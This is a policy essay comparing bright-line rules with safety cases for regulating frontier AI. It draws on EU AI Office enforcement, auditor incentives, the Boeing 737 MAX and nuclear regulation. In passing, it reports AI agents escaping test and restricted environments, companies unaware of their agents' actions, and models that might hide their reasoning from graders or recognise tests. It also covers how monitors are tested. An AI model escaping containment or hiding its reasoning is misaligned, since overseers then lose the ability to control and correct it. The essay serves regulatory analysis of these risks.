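When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said that it protected model weights with more than 100 security controls, including two-person authorisation for access and limits on how much data could leave its systems. It also said that this level of protection wasn't meant to stop sophisticated insiders. No outside auditor seems to have published a test of these controls.

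European rules don't guarantee such a test. The *Code of Practice* calls for independent security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the company makes that judgement first, so a developer with a large security team can decide that it doesn't need one. It must still tell the AI Office which measures it uses and how far they match outside guidance such as RAND's report, which gives officials a description to question. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several others have signed the code, xAI has signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta has refused to sign. According to the European Commission, the signatories belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, meant to make them apply the code coherently.

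Illinois's outside audits will test each developer against its own safety framework. If the developer has committed to two-person approval for every copy, the auditor can check all the copies with a short program, but if it has committed only to "strong access controls", the auditor will first have to decide what that means.

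## Does government's limited expertise count for or against fixed rules?

Most of the people who understand frontier AI best work for the companies that build it. Supporters and opponents of bright-line rules both accept this, and each side thinks it helps their case.

Schuett and colleagues think government's limited expertise counts against detailed rules. They say judging a company's safety practices is "significantly easier" than specifying them, and suggest that officials can ask outside specialists about whatever they can't judge themselves. They would have developers work out the safeguards and explain them to the regulator, because developers employ many of the leading safety researchers and invented many of the existing methods.

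Defenders of bright lines reply that a regulator needs expertise every time it reviews a safety case, but needs it for a rule mainly at the drafting stage, when it can borrow the experts. To take an example with invented figures, a government that borrows 20 experts for three months to write security rules uses five person-years of expert work. Suppose it instead reviews safety cases from six developers that each release four models a year. If each review takes three experts one month, the reviews use six person-years every year. Someone still has to inspect companies under the rules, but an ordinary security auditor can check encryption settings, and there are far more security auditors than people who can assess a frontier model.

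### What the two sides disagree about

The answer depends on how much an official has to know to recognise a bad safety case. If it takes much less knowledge than writing a good rule, a regulator with limited expertise should review safety cases. If it takes about as much, the regulator would do better to use that knowledge once, to write a rule, and rely on the rule while it stays current.

Schuett and colleagues cite no evidence that judging is easier than writing rules, though there is good reason to think it often is. A rule has to suit every developer, including those whose next model will work differently, while a reviewer has to understand only one company's model and safeguards.

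A competent outsider can often spot a calculation in a safety case that doesn't add up, or a claim with no test behind it. It is much harder to notice that the safety case has left out a danger, as the Nimrod aircraft's did, because the reviewer must already know that the danger belongs there. An official who has a full list of dangers and knows what to do about each already knows most of what she needs to write a rule.

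An incomplete list of risks is more useful to a reviewer than to someone drafting a rule. The reviewer can ask the developer what else might go wrong, but a rule based on the same list would let the developer ignore any risk missing from it.

It also matters whether only the companies know the answer or nobody does. Experts broadly agree on how to encrypt a file, so a government without cryptographers can copy what they recommend. But if experts disagree about how to test a model for dangerous abilities, borrowing 20 of them will produce a compromise at best. A reviewer would also lack an accepted measure of whether the developer's tests were good enough.

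Schuett and colleagues point out that American nuclear regulation began with concrete rules written by the government's own experts. The Atomic Energy Commission could write them because it also ran much of the country's nuclear research. Governments didn't develop frontier AI, so this precedent is less encouraging for bright lines.

Schuett and colleagues don't treat government's limited expertise as a reason for light oversight either. They want regulators eventually to be able to assess safety cases without outside help, and suggest that some officials could work permanently in developers' offices. Their approach therefore depends on governments hiring the experts they now lack.

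### Who the regulators are

The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, has about 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* Only some of them examine models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people in late July. Three days later, Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Even if the two groups don't overlap, their 74 people are fewer than the 90 to 120 supervisors that six developers would need at the rate the Federal Reserve used for large banks.

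The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and a budget of about £66 million a year. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has had much less money. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute.

By 2025 OpenAI had about 3,000 employees and Anthropic more than 1,000. Many of those people sell products or run offices, so comparing totals overstates the gap in expertise between developers and government. But a developer's safety team can examine unreleased models whenever it likes, while a government has to get access first.

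The British and American bodies depend on developers' cooperation for that access. CSIS reports that the American centre has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, and that the executive order of June 2026 kept such testing voluntary. Neither body can block a release based on the results.

The AI Office has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, order companies to reduce risks and impose fines, according to the law-firm site WSGR Data Advisor (2026). It can also interview companies' staff during an investigation, and in extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model (etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026)).

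Britain has shown that a government can recruit people who understand frontier models, but it hasn't given them enforcement powers. The EU has those powers but is still recruiting. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told AFP that the AI Office's staffing was nowhere near enough for the risks.

### What the EU has done with its powers

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had already reported them on the 26th. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests.

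The security questions concerned what companies do. According to Nemko Digital, which sells certification services, the Commission wanted evidence of how developers stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked what access developers give outside evaluators and whether they act on the evaluators' recommendations.

On 9 November, 11 weeks after the first requests, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that every company had replied and that officials were still analysing the replies (DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*). That pace isn't especially slow for a new regulator, since someone who understands security has to read each company's account of how it protects its weights.

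On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the models that had escaped their test environments. It asked which models were involved and how the companies had changed their practices since. The two companies had told the Commission about their best-known incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But Virkkunen said officials had learned of other cases from the press, and that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). A reporting deadline can't help with an incident the company hasn't noticed, and a safety case is unlikely to mention it either.

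*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents at all. Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, argue that the current rules don't apply to research, testing or development. The Commission replies that it can act from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market. A clear line in the Act, such as a model's first use inside the company, would have settled this dispute in a way that more AI researchers would not.

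Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in October, but in November Virkkunen still called formal investigations a possible next step. On 4 December, ΚΥΠΕ's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that both companies were expected to face formal investigations. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign group, had said that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*), and four months in, the AI Office has mostly asked questions.

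The EU has few ways yet to check what developers tell it. Uuk describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complain that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. The Commission is building its own secure environments for testing models, and the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser. But legal powers don't guarantee quick access, since it took the EU months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the American export restrictions.

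### Borrowing from standards bodies

A legislature that lacks engineers can require companies to follow a technical standard that engineers have already written. Since 1996, US law has required federal agencies to use such standards where practical. An agency normally adopts one particular edition, so a later edition doesn't bind anyone until the agency adopts it. This stops a private standards body from changing the law on its own, but it can leave old requirements in force for decades. The US workplace safety agency adopted many industry standards in the early 1970s, and 50 years later some of its rules still cited editions from the 1960s.

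Standards bodies get most of their money from membership fees and sales of their documents. Employers usually pay for the time their experts spend on the committees, and large companies can afford to send more people than universities or campaign groups can. So the drafters may know the subject very well and still prefer requirements their employers already meet, as the offshore oil industry's standards showed. NIST is a partial exception because taxpayers fund it.

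Borrowing a standard also works only where a good one exists. A regulator could adopt NIST's encryption standard now, but it would have to wait for a standard for dangerous-capability tests. The delays to the EU's standards for high-risk AI systems suggest the wait could be long.

### Borrowing from security agencies

Governments know more than AI companies about some subjects. Intelligence agencies know how foreign states steal secrets, because they uncover such thefts and also steal secrets themselves. Nuclear weapons designers know which facts would help someone build a bomb. In 2025 Anthropic announced that it had built a filter for dangerous nuclear questions with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons. Anthropic couldn't easily have done this alone, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret.

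The gap in expertise between government and AI companies is therefore smallest, and perhaps reversed, in protecting model weights from foreign states. A government could ask its security agencies to write the rules for that protection or to carry out the simulated attacks that RAND recommends at its higher security levels.

Taxpayers fund these agencies, so they don't depend on a developer for their income, but they have other interests. An agency that wants to read other countries' messages, for example, may not always want everyone to have the strongest possible encryption. In 2006 NIST published a set of methods for generating the random numbers that encryption needs, including one promoted by the National Security Agency. Cryptographers soon showed that whoever had chosen that method's constants could have kept a secret way to predict its output. Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 strengthened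 the suspicion that the NSA had done this, and NIST then told people to stop using the method.

Secrecy causes a further problem for bright lines. If an agency sets a limit for reasons it can't disclose, outsiders can check whether a company has complied but not whether the limit is any good.

### Licensing private verifiers

Governments can also license private experts to do the checking. California's SB 813, introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, would originally have had the state attorney general approve private organisations to set safety criteria for AI and certify developers against them. A certified developer would have gained some legal protection in lawsuits over harm caused by its model. The attorney general could have withdrawn an organisation's approval if its methods became obsolete.

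The developer would choose and pay its own verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to be lenient. The legal protection strengthens that incentive, because a developer would value the certificate even if the inspection were poor. Competition might improve verifiers' methods, but it could also help developers find the most lenient one.

AB 1405, a California bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, is more modest. It would make AI auditors enrol with the state, limit their conflicts of interest and let people report misconduct. The company being audited would still pay its auditor. Enrolment would let the public see who the auditors are, but not whether they are good at auditing AI.

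The FRONTIER Act would also make the largest developers hire a verifier, and it would give officials more say in how the verifier works, because the Under Secretary has to approve each applicant's benchmarks and methods. Officials would then need expertise mainly when approving a method, not every time a verifier examines a model, which is close to what defenders of bright lines want. But if officials can't tell a good benchmark from a poor one, they might approve a poor one, and verifiers would use it on every model until somebody noticed the problem.

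The European Commission is developing requirements for the independence and qualifications of the outside evaluators who test models under its code of practice. It has also invited bids to provide technical help with AI safety, including evaluations of AI agents, according to its AI Act help service. The regulator pays the experts it hires this way, so they have no reason to please a developer unless they hope to work for one later.

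The best evidence on payment comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit on particles in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of the readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

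The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the payment. It does show that auditors may lie even about a bright line, here a number on a meter. But a second person could take the same reading and catch the lie. Rechecking a verifier's opinion that a model has "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" would be much harder. An AI regulator could charge developers a fee and choose the verifiers itself, which would keep the cost off taxpayers without letting developers choose their own verifiers.

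### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the plane in 2017 with a great deal of help from Boeing. American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees belonged to the unit that did this, and Boeing paid their salaries and managed their careers. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of those who answered said they had experienced undue pressure.

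The FAA also handed over more of the work as certification went on. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA had delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans to Boeing at first, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that ending delegation altogether would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

The FAA never properly understood MCAS. In the early design, the system worked only at high speed and could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but important FAA staff didn't learn of the change. A House committee that investigated the crashes found that when the system activated unexpectedly in a simulator, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond and had considered the result catastrophic. Boeing employees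 authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test but didn't tell the agency.

Aviation already had something close to a bright line for this danger. Under FAA guidance, no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe. But Boeing judged which failures counted as catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS failure and react within about four seconds, so it gave the failure a lower rating. That rating made it acceptable for the system to rely on one sensor.

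Both sides can cite the Boeing case. Schuett and colleagues could point out that the FAA had some of the most detailed rules of any regulator, and that it needed Boeing's staff partly because it had so many requirements to check. Detailed rules didn't make up for the shortage of engineers, and a well-staffed FAA might have questioned the four-second assumption.

Defenders of bright lines have the stronger case on the decision that mattered most, the FAA's review of MCAS. The FAA only had to judge whether Boeing's assessment of the system was right, which Schuett and colleagues consider easier than writing one. The agency failed because Boeing had the relevant facts and didn't share them. An inspector with a wiring diagram could have enforced a rule that no automatic system may push the nose down based on a single sensor. Drafters could have written that rule without foreseeing MCAS, since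 aircraft designers had used backup sensors for decades. Boeing eventually fixed MCAS by making it compare two sensors.

More expertise might not have been enough either. After the first crash, the FAA's analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The agency relied on a warning to pilots and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came about three months after that estimate.

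A bright-line rule for AI could fail as the aviation rule did if the developer decides when it applies. Suppose a law required two people to approve every copy of a "high-risk" model's weights but let each company rate its own models. A company could avoid the requirement by giving its model a lower rating, and an official would need to understand the model to challenge that rating. If the law covered every model trained with more than a set amount of compute, the official would need only the training records to check whether it applied.

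In December 2020 Congress kept the delegation system but required the FAA to approve the employees a manufacturer chooses to act on the agency's behalf. Before the FAA delegates a decision about a critical design feature, it must also review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. That review still requires FAA engineers who can tell whether a four-second reaction time is realistic.

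## Can fixed rules and safety cases be combined?

Nuclear regulators have combined fixed rules with safety cases for decades. They do it in three ways, and most plants are subject to more than one:

- The regulator sets minimum requirements for every plant, and the operator writes a safety case for the dangers those requirements don't reach.
- The operator estimates the risk in its safety case, and the regulator compares the estimate with a fixed number.
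- The regulator accepts a safety case, and the limits that the operator proposed in it become binding conditions.

An AI regulator could apply three kinds of requirement to a single training run. It could require every developer to encrypt its weights and cut its training servers off from the internet. It could also set a maximum yearly probability that the model causes a disaster. And if the developer's safety case relied on staff answering every alarm within ten minutes, the regulator could make that a condition. The developer would then be in breach if an alarm had gone unanswered for 11 minutes and the run was still going.

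Conditions taken from a developer's own safety case should fit its systems better than minimum requirements written for all developers. But these conditions would differ from one developer to another, so outsiders would find it harder to tell whether the regulator was treating developers equally.

### Britain's levels and objectives

The Office for Nuclear Regulation licenses Britain's nuclear sites. Its inspectors judge safety cases with the help of a published guide, ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), which sets two numbers for each of several risks. A risk above the higher number, called a level, is normally intolerable. Once a risk is below the lower number, called an objective, inspectors normally stop pressing for improvements. (A millisievert, or mSv, is a unit of radiation dose.)

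| Risk | Level | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly dose to anyone off the site in normal operation | 1 mSv, also a legal limit | 0.02 mSv |
| Average yearly dose to a group of radiation workers | 10 mSv | 0.5 mSv |
| Yearly chance that an accident kills a given member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Yearly chance of an accident that kills 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

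Nuclear operators have the same duty as offshore ones to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and ONR applies that duty both above and below every numerical threshold. If a plant gives its most exposed neighbour 1.2 mSv a year, the operator is breaking the law, and no safety case can make that legal. At 0.3 mSv, it has to show that it couldn't reasonably do better. At 0.01 mSv, it has met the objective, but it should still fit a cheap filter that would halve the dose. The duty therefore gives companies a reason to do better than the limit, which numerical limits alone often don't.

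Most of the levels aren't strict, and they are no longer called limits. *The new safety assessment principles*, an account by the consultancy Risktec of the revision that renamed them, explains that an operator may exceed a level if it has an extremely robust argument that it can't reasonably reduce the risk further. Only the levels that are also legal limits, such as 1 mSv for the public, are bright lines.

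ONR also gives good engineering practice priority over the numbers, and has found that plants that follow it generally end up with risks that are at least tolerable. This is sensible, because an estimated accident probability can change a great deal with one assumption. Suppose a plant loses outside power once every ten years, and each of its two backup generators fails to start one time in 100. If the generators fail independently, the plant will lose all power with a yearly probability of

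0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 100,000

But contaminated fuel could stop both generators. If the second fails one time in ten when the first has failed, the probability is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000

The equipment is the same in both calculations. Two such assumptions could move a plant's calculated result from the level to the objective.

British operators also have to keep to the limits in their own safety cases. Under a standard licence condition, an operator must produce an adequate safety case that identifies the "conditions and limits necessary in the interests of safety", according to the consultation draft of the new edition of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). For example, if the safety case shows that fuel stays intact up to a certain temperature, the operator sets a lower limit for daily use, and an inspector can check the plant's temperature records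 against that limit. The operator needs the regulator's agreement to change any limit the regulator has formally approved.

This is stricter than the American AI laws and bills, which let a developer loosen its own safety framework if it explains why. It also makes it harder for companies to promise little in the first place. ONR expects an adequate safety case to show that the operator has reduced risk as far as reasonably practicable, so a case with few commitments may fail.

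### American nuclear rules after Three Mile Island

The American government started out knowing more about nuclear power than the industry it regulated, unlike governments that oversee AI today. Federal law kept reactors in government hands from 1946 to 1954, and the Navy's reactor programme directed construction of the country's first full-scale civil nuclear power station, which opened in 1957.

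Detailed nuclear rules accumulated in the late 1960s and the 1970s. One, from 1974, covers accidents in which a large cooling pipe suddenly breaks. The operator has to calculate what would happen and show that the metal tubes around the fuel would stay below 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. Regulators and engineers spent years working on this kind of accident.

The accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979 began instead with a small valve that stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took this to mean it had closed. Other instruments led them to think the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. President Carter's commission on the accident concluded that the industry and its regulator had come to treat compliance with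 the rules as if it were safety. A government-funded study had estimated in 1975 that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than large pipe breaks did, but the study had little influence on the rules.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over reactor safety in 1975, first responded to the accident with a long list of new requirements, on everything from control-room design to operator training. The move away from detailed rules came later and took more than a decade. In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals, one of which is that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death. Americans then had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the goal allowed an added risk of about 1 in 2 million a year. From 1988 the NRC had operators look for weak points in every plant, and nearly all did so by calculating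 the probability of different accidents. In 1995 it announced that it would use such calculations throughout its work.

The NRC calls this approach risk-informed, because the calculations influence its decisions but don't replace the engineering rules. It adopted the approach because Three Mile Island had shown that the rules could direct attention to the wrong accident, and because operators complained that some requirements cost a lot and did little for safety. By then there were also enough records of failed pumps and valves to make the calculations more credible.

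Emergency generators show how this works. Under a typical licence, a plant with a broken generator had 72 hours to repair it before it had to start shutting down. Suppose the calculations show that a missing generator raises the yearly probability of core damage by 1 in 100,000. The added risk from one repair is then

10^−5 × 3 ÷ 365 = 8 × 10^−8 for three days

10^−5 × 14 ÷ 365 = 4 × 10^−7 for 14 days

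After studying calculations like these, the NRC allowed some plants 14 days. An inspector still has a fixed deadline to check, and the experts argued about probability earlier, when the NRC was choosing the number.

The method can also weaken a deadline that should have held. In 2001 NRC staff drafted an order for the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by 31 December and look for cracks. The owner wanted more time, and the NRC, relying partly on a risk estimate, let it run until 16 February. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving less than half an inch of lining to hold back the cooling water. The GAO later found that the risk estimate was flawed and too low. (The hole had been growing for years, so ordinary inspections had missed it as well.)

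### Can anyone put a number on AI risk?

A limit on AI risk might prohibit a model from raising the yearly probability of a given disaster by more than a stated amount. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that such limits would be the ideal basis for deciding when a model needs more safeguards, but that nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably enough. Aviation has a limit of this kind, under which failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. But aircraft engineers have long records of how often parts fail, while AI developers have no comparable records for disasters that haven't happened.

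A hypothetical example shows the difficulty. A regulator decides that a model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a mass-casualty biological attack. It assumes that 20 groups attempt an attack each year and that two of them would use the model. If the model raises each group's chance of success by u, the added probability is about 2u, so u can't exceed 0.00005. To show that novices with the model succeed less often than that, the developer would need about 60,000 trials in a row without a success (by the rule of three, 3 ÷ 60,000 = 0.00005). If 200 groups attempt an attack instead of 20, and the same share of them use the model, the limit on u is ten times lower, and no intelligence agency could say with any confidence which number of groups is right.

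Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds. A regulator or company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then traces the steps by which a model could lead to harm, estimates the capability at which the risk would become too high, and chooses safeguards that would bring the risk back down. After that, testers measure the capability rather than the risk. Even so, Koessler and colleagues want the risk limit to inform the choice of threshold without settling it. The NRC set its generator deadlines in a similar way, but with much better data.

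One argument for writing down an acceptable level of risk, even when the estimates are poor, is that it prevents motivated reasoning. Koessler and colleagues point out that a company then can't decide that a higher risk is acceptable after it has seen the results. But a written limit also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. They think regulators are the most legitimate people to set the limit, because doing so involves weighing possible deaths among some people against benefits to others.

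Later proposals still rely mainly on capabilities. The EU's code of practice, from 2025, asks developers to define tiers of risk in terms of what their models can do, and makes risk estimates an optional addition. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed shared capability limits that a developer could pass only after proving that its safeguards were adequate, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They would base the limits on other tests and on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

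perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it one in two has a perplexity of 2, so lower scores are better.

A perplexity limit would be precise, but it isn't ready for use in law. The score depends on the text and on how a developer's software divides it. InfoCom cites a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published scores for its own models, but it computed them with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

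### Which should come first?

Schuett and colleagues would start mostly with principles and add rules later. They base this advice on seven assumptions and accept that people who reject some of them might prefer more rules.

Two of those assumptions could support the opposite order. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and that developers' incentives don't match the public interest. Their plan depends on close oversight by regulators and third parties, but that oversight is weakest at the start. A defender of bright lines could argue that, until governments have hired enough experts, developers will decide for themselves what a principle requires. A small staff could still enforce a few rules on reporting incidents, keeping records and giving evaluators access, and these would provide much of the information officials need to write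 better rules later.

The two sides are closer than they look, because Schuett and colleagues would already make some requirements into rules, particularly on reporting. They mainly disagree about safeguards whose details experts haven't settled. A legislature that fixes one too early may make developers spend money on the wrong protection, but if it waits, developers may operate without any protection while officials learn.

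Nuclear history gives some support to starting with a crude rule. In 1950, before anyone had built a commercial reactor, an advisory committee to the Atomic Energy Commission proposed that nobody should live within a certain distance of a large one:

distance in miles = 0.01 × √(heat output in kilowatts)

Under the committee's formula, a modern reactor producing 3 million kilowatts of heat would need about 17 miles of clearance on every side. The committee didn't have to know how an accident would unfold, because distance helps in almost any accident. But the formula would have ruled out most sites near cities, and designers soon proposed thick containment buildings instead. Regulators judged those designs case by case before they adopted more detailed siting rules in 1962. The distance rule was useful while few other safeguards were available, and regulators moved away from it once engineers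 could argue for a better one.

The nearest AI equivalent to distance is isolation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the responsible approach at present is to train frontier models without live internet access. A regulator could require this of every developer without understanding why a model might misbehave. The rule would inconvenience developers who want to train agents on live websites, and they would ask for exceptions, much as reactor designers did. But the attack on Hugging Face and the September incident at OpenAI both began with agents getting out of restricted environments, so there is already a case for such a rule, even without a mature science of testing.

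### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, eight days after that second incident, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.) OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

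OpenAI's guidelines cover how a developer trains, contains and monitors a model. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague must look for flaws in each safety case and write a dissent, and the training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the training run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the automated graders scoring a model's work shouldn't see its step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded on its reasoning might learn to hide what it is doing.

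Several of these safeguards could become bright-line rules with little change, although others would need a number that OpenAI hasn't published.

| Safeguard | Could an inspector check it as a fixed rule? |
|---|---|
| Written dissent and a reply | Yes, but not whether the dissent was a serious one |
| Approval by every senior reviewer | Yes, from dated signatures |
| Records of agents' activity that nobody can alter | Yes, by trying to alter one |
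| Graders that can't see a model's reasoning | Yes, by looking at what the graders receive |
| Automatic pause when staff don't answer a priority alert | Yes, once the rule sets a time limit |
| A block on models that too often recognise tests | Only if the rule also specifies the measure and the score |
| Monitoring that catches most misbehaviour | Partly |
| The conclusion that the run is safe enough | No |

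An inspector could test the monitoring by planting 200 examples of known misbehaviour in the records. A rule could require the monitor to flag at least 190 of them, or 95%. But the result would apply only to the kinds of misbehaviour the inspector had thought to plant. The safety case would have to address whether the monitor would notice new kinds.

The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls them a good list but doubts that following all of it would amount to a sufficient safety case for a very advanced model. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it. That change would suit a fixed reporting rule, because the developer couldn't avoid a report by saying that nothing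 had happened. Someone would still have to decide what the model was attempting.

OpenAI says that by November it was using safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. It had also signed agreements with four outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine claims, for example that training didn't reward models for working against their developers, and can publish its conclusions even if they are unfavourable. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including some of the evidence.

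Everyone who can veto a training run works for OpenAI, and the company can rewrite the guidelines whenever it likes. It does say it wants binding law. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national safety requirements based on capabilities. If Congress gave a regulator powers like those in a British nuclear licence, OpenAI would still write its own safety case and propose its own time limit for answering an alert. But once the regulator had approved that limit, the company would need permission to lengthen it.
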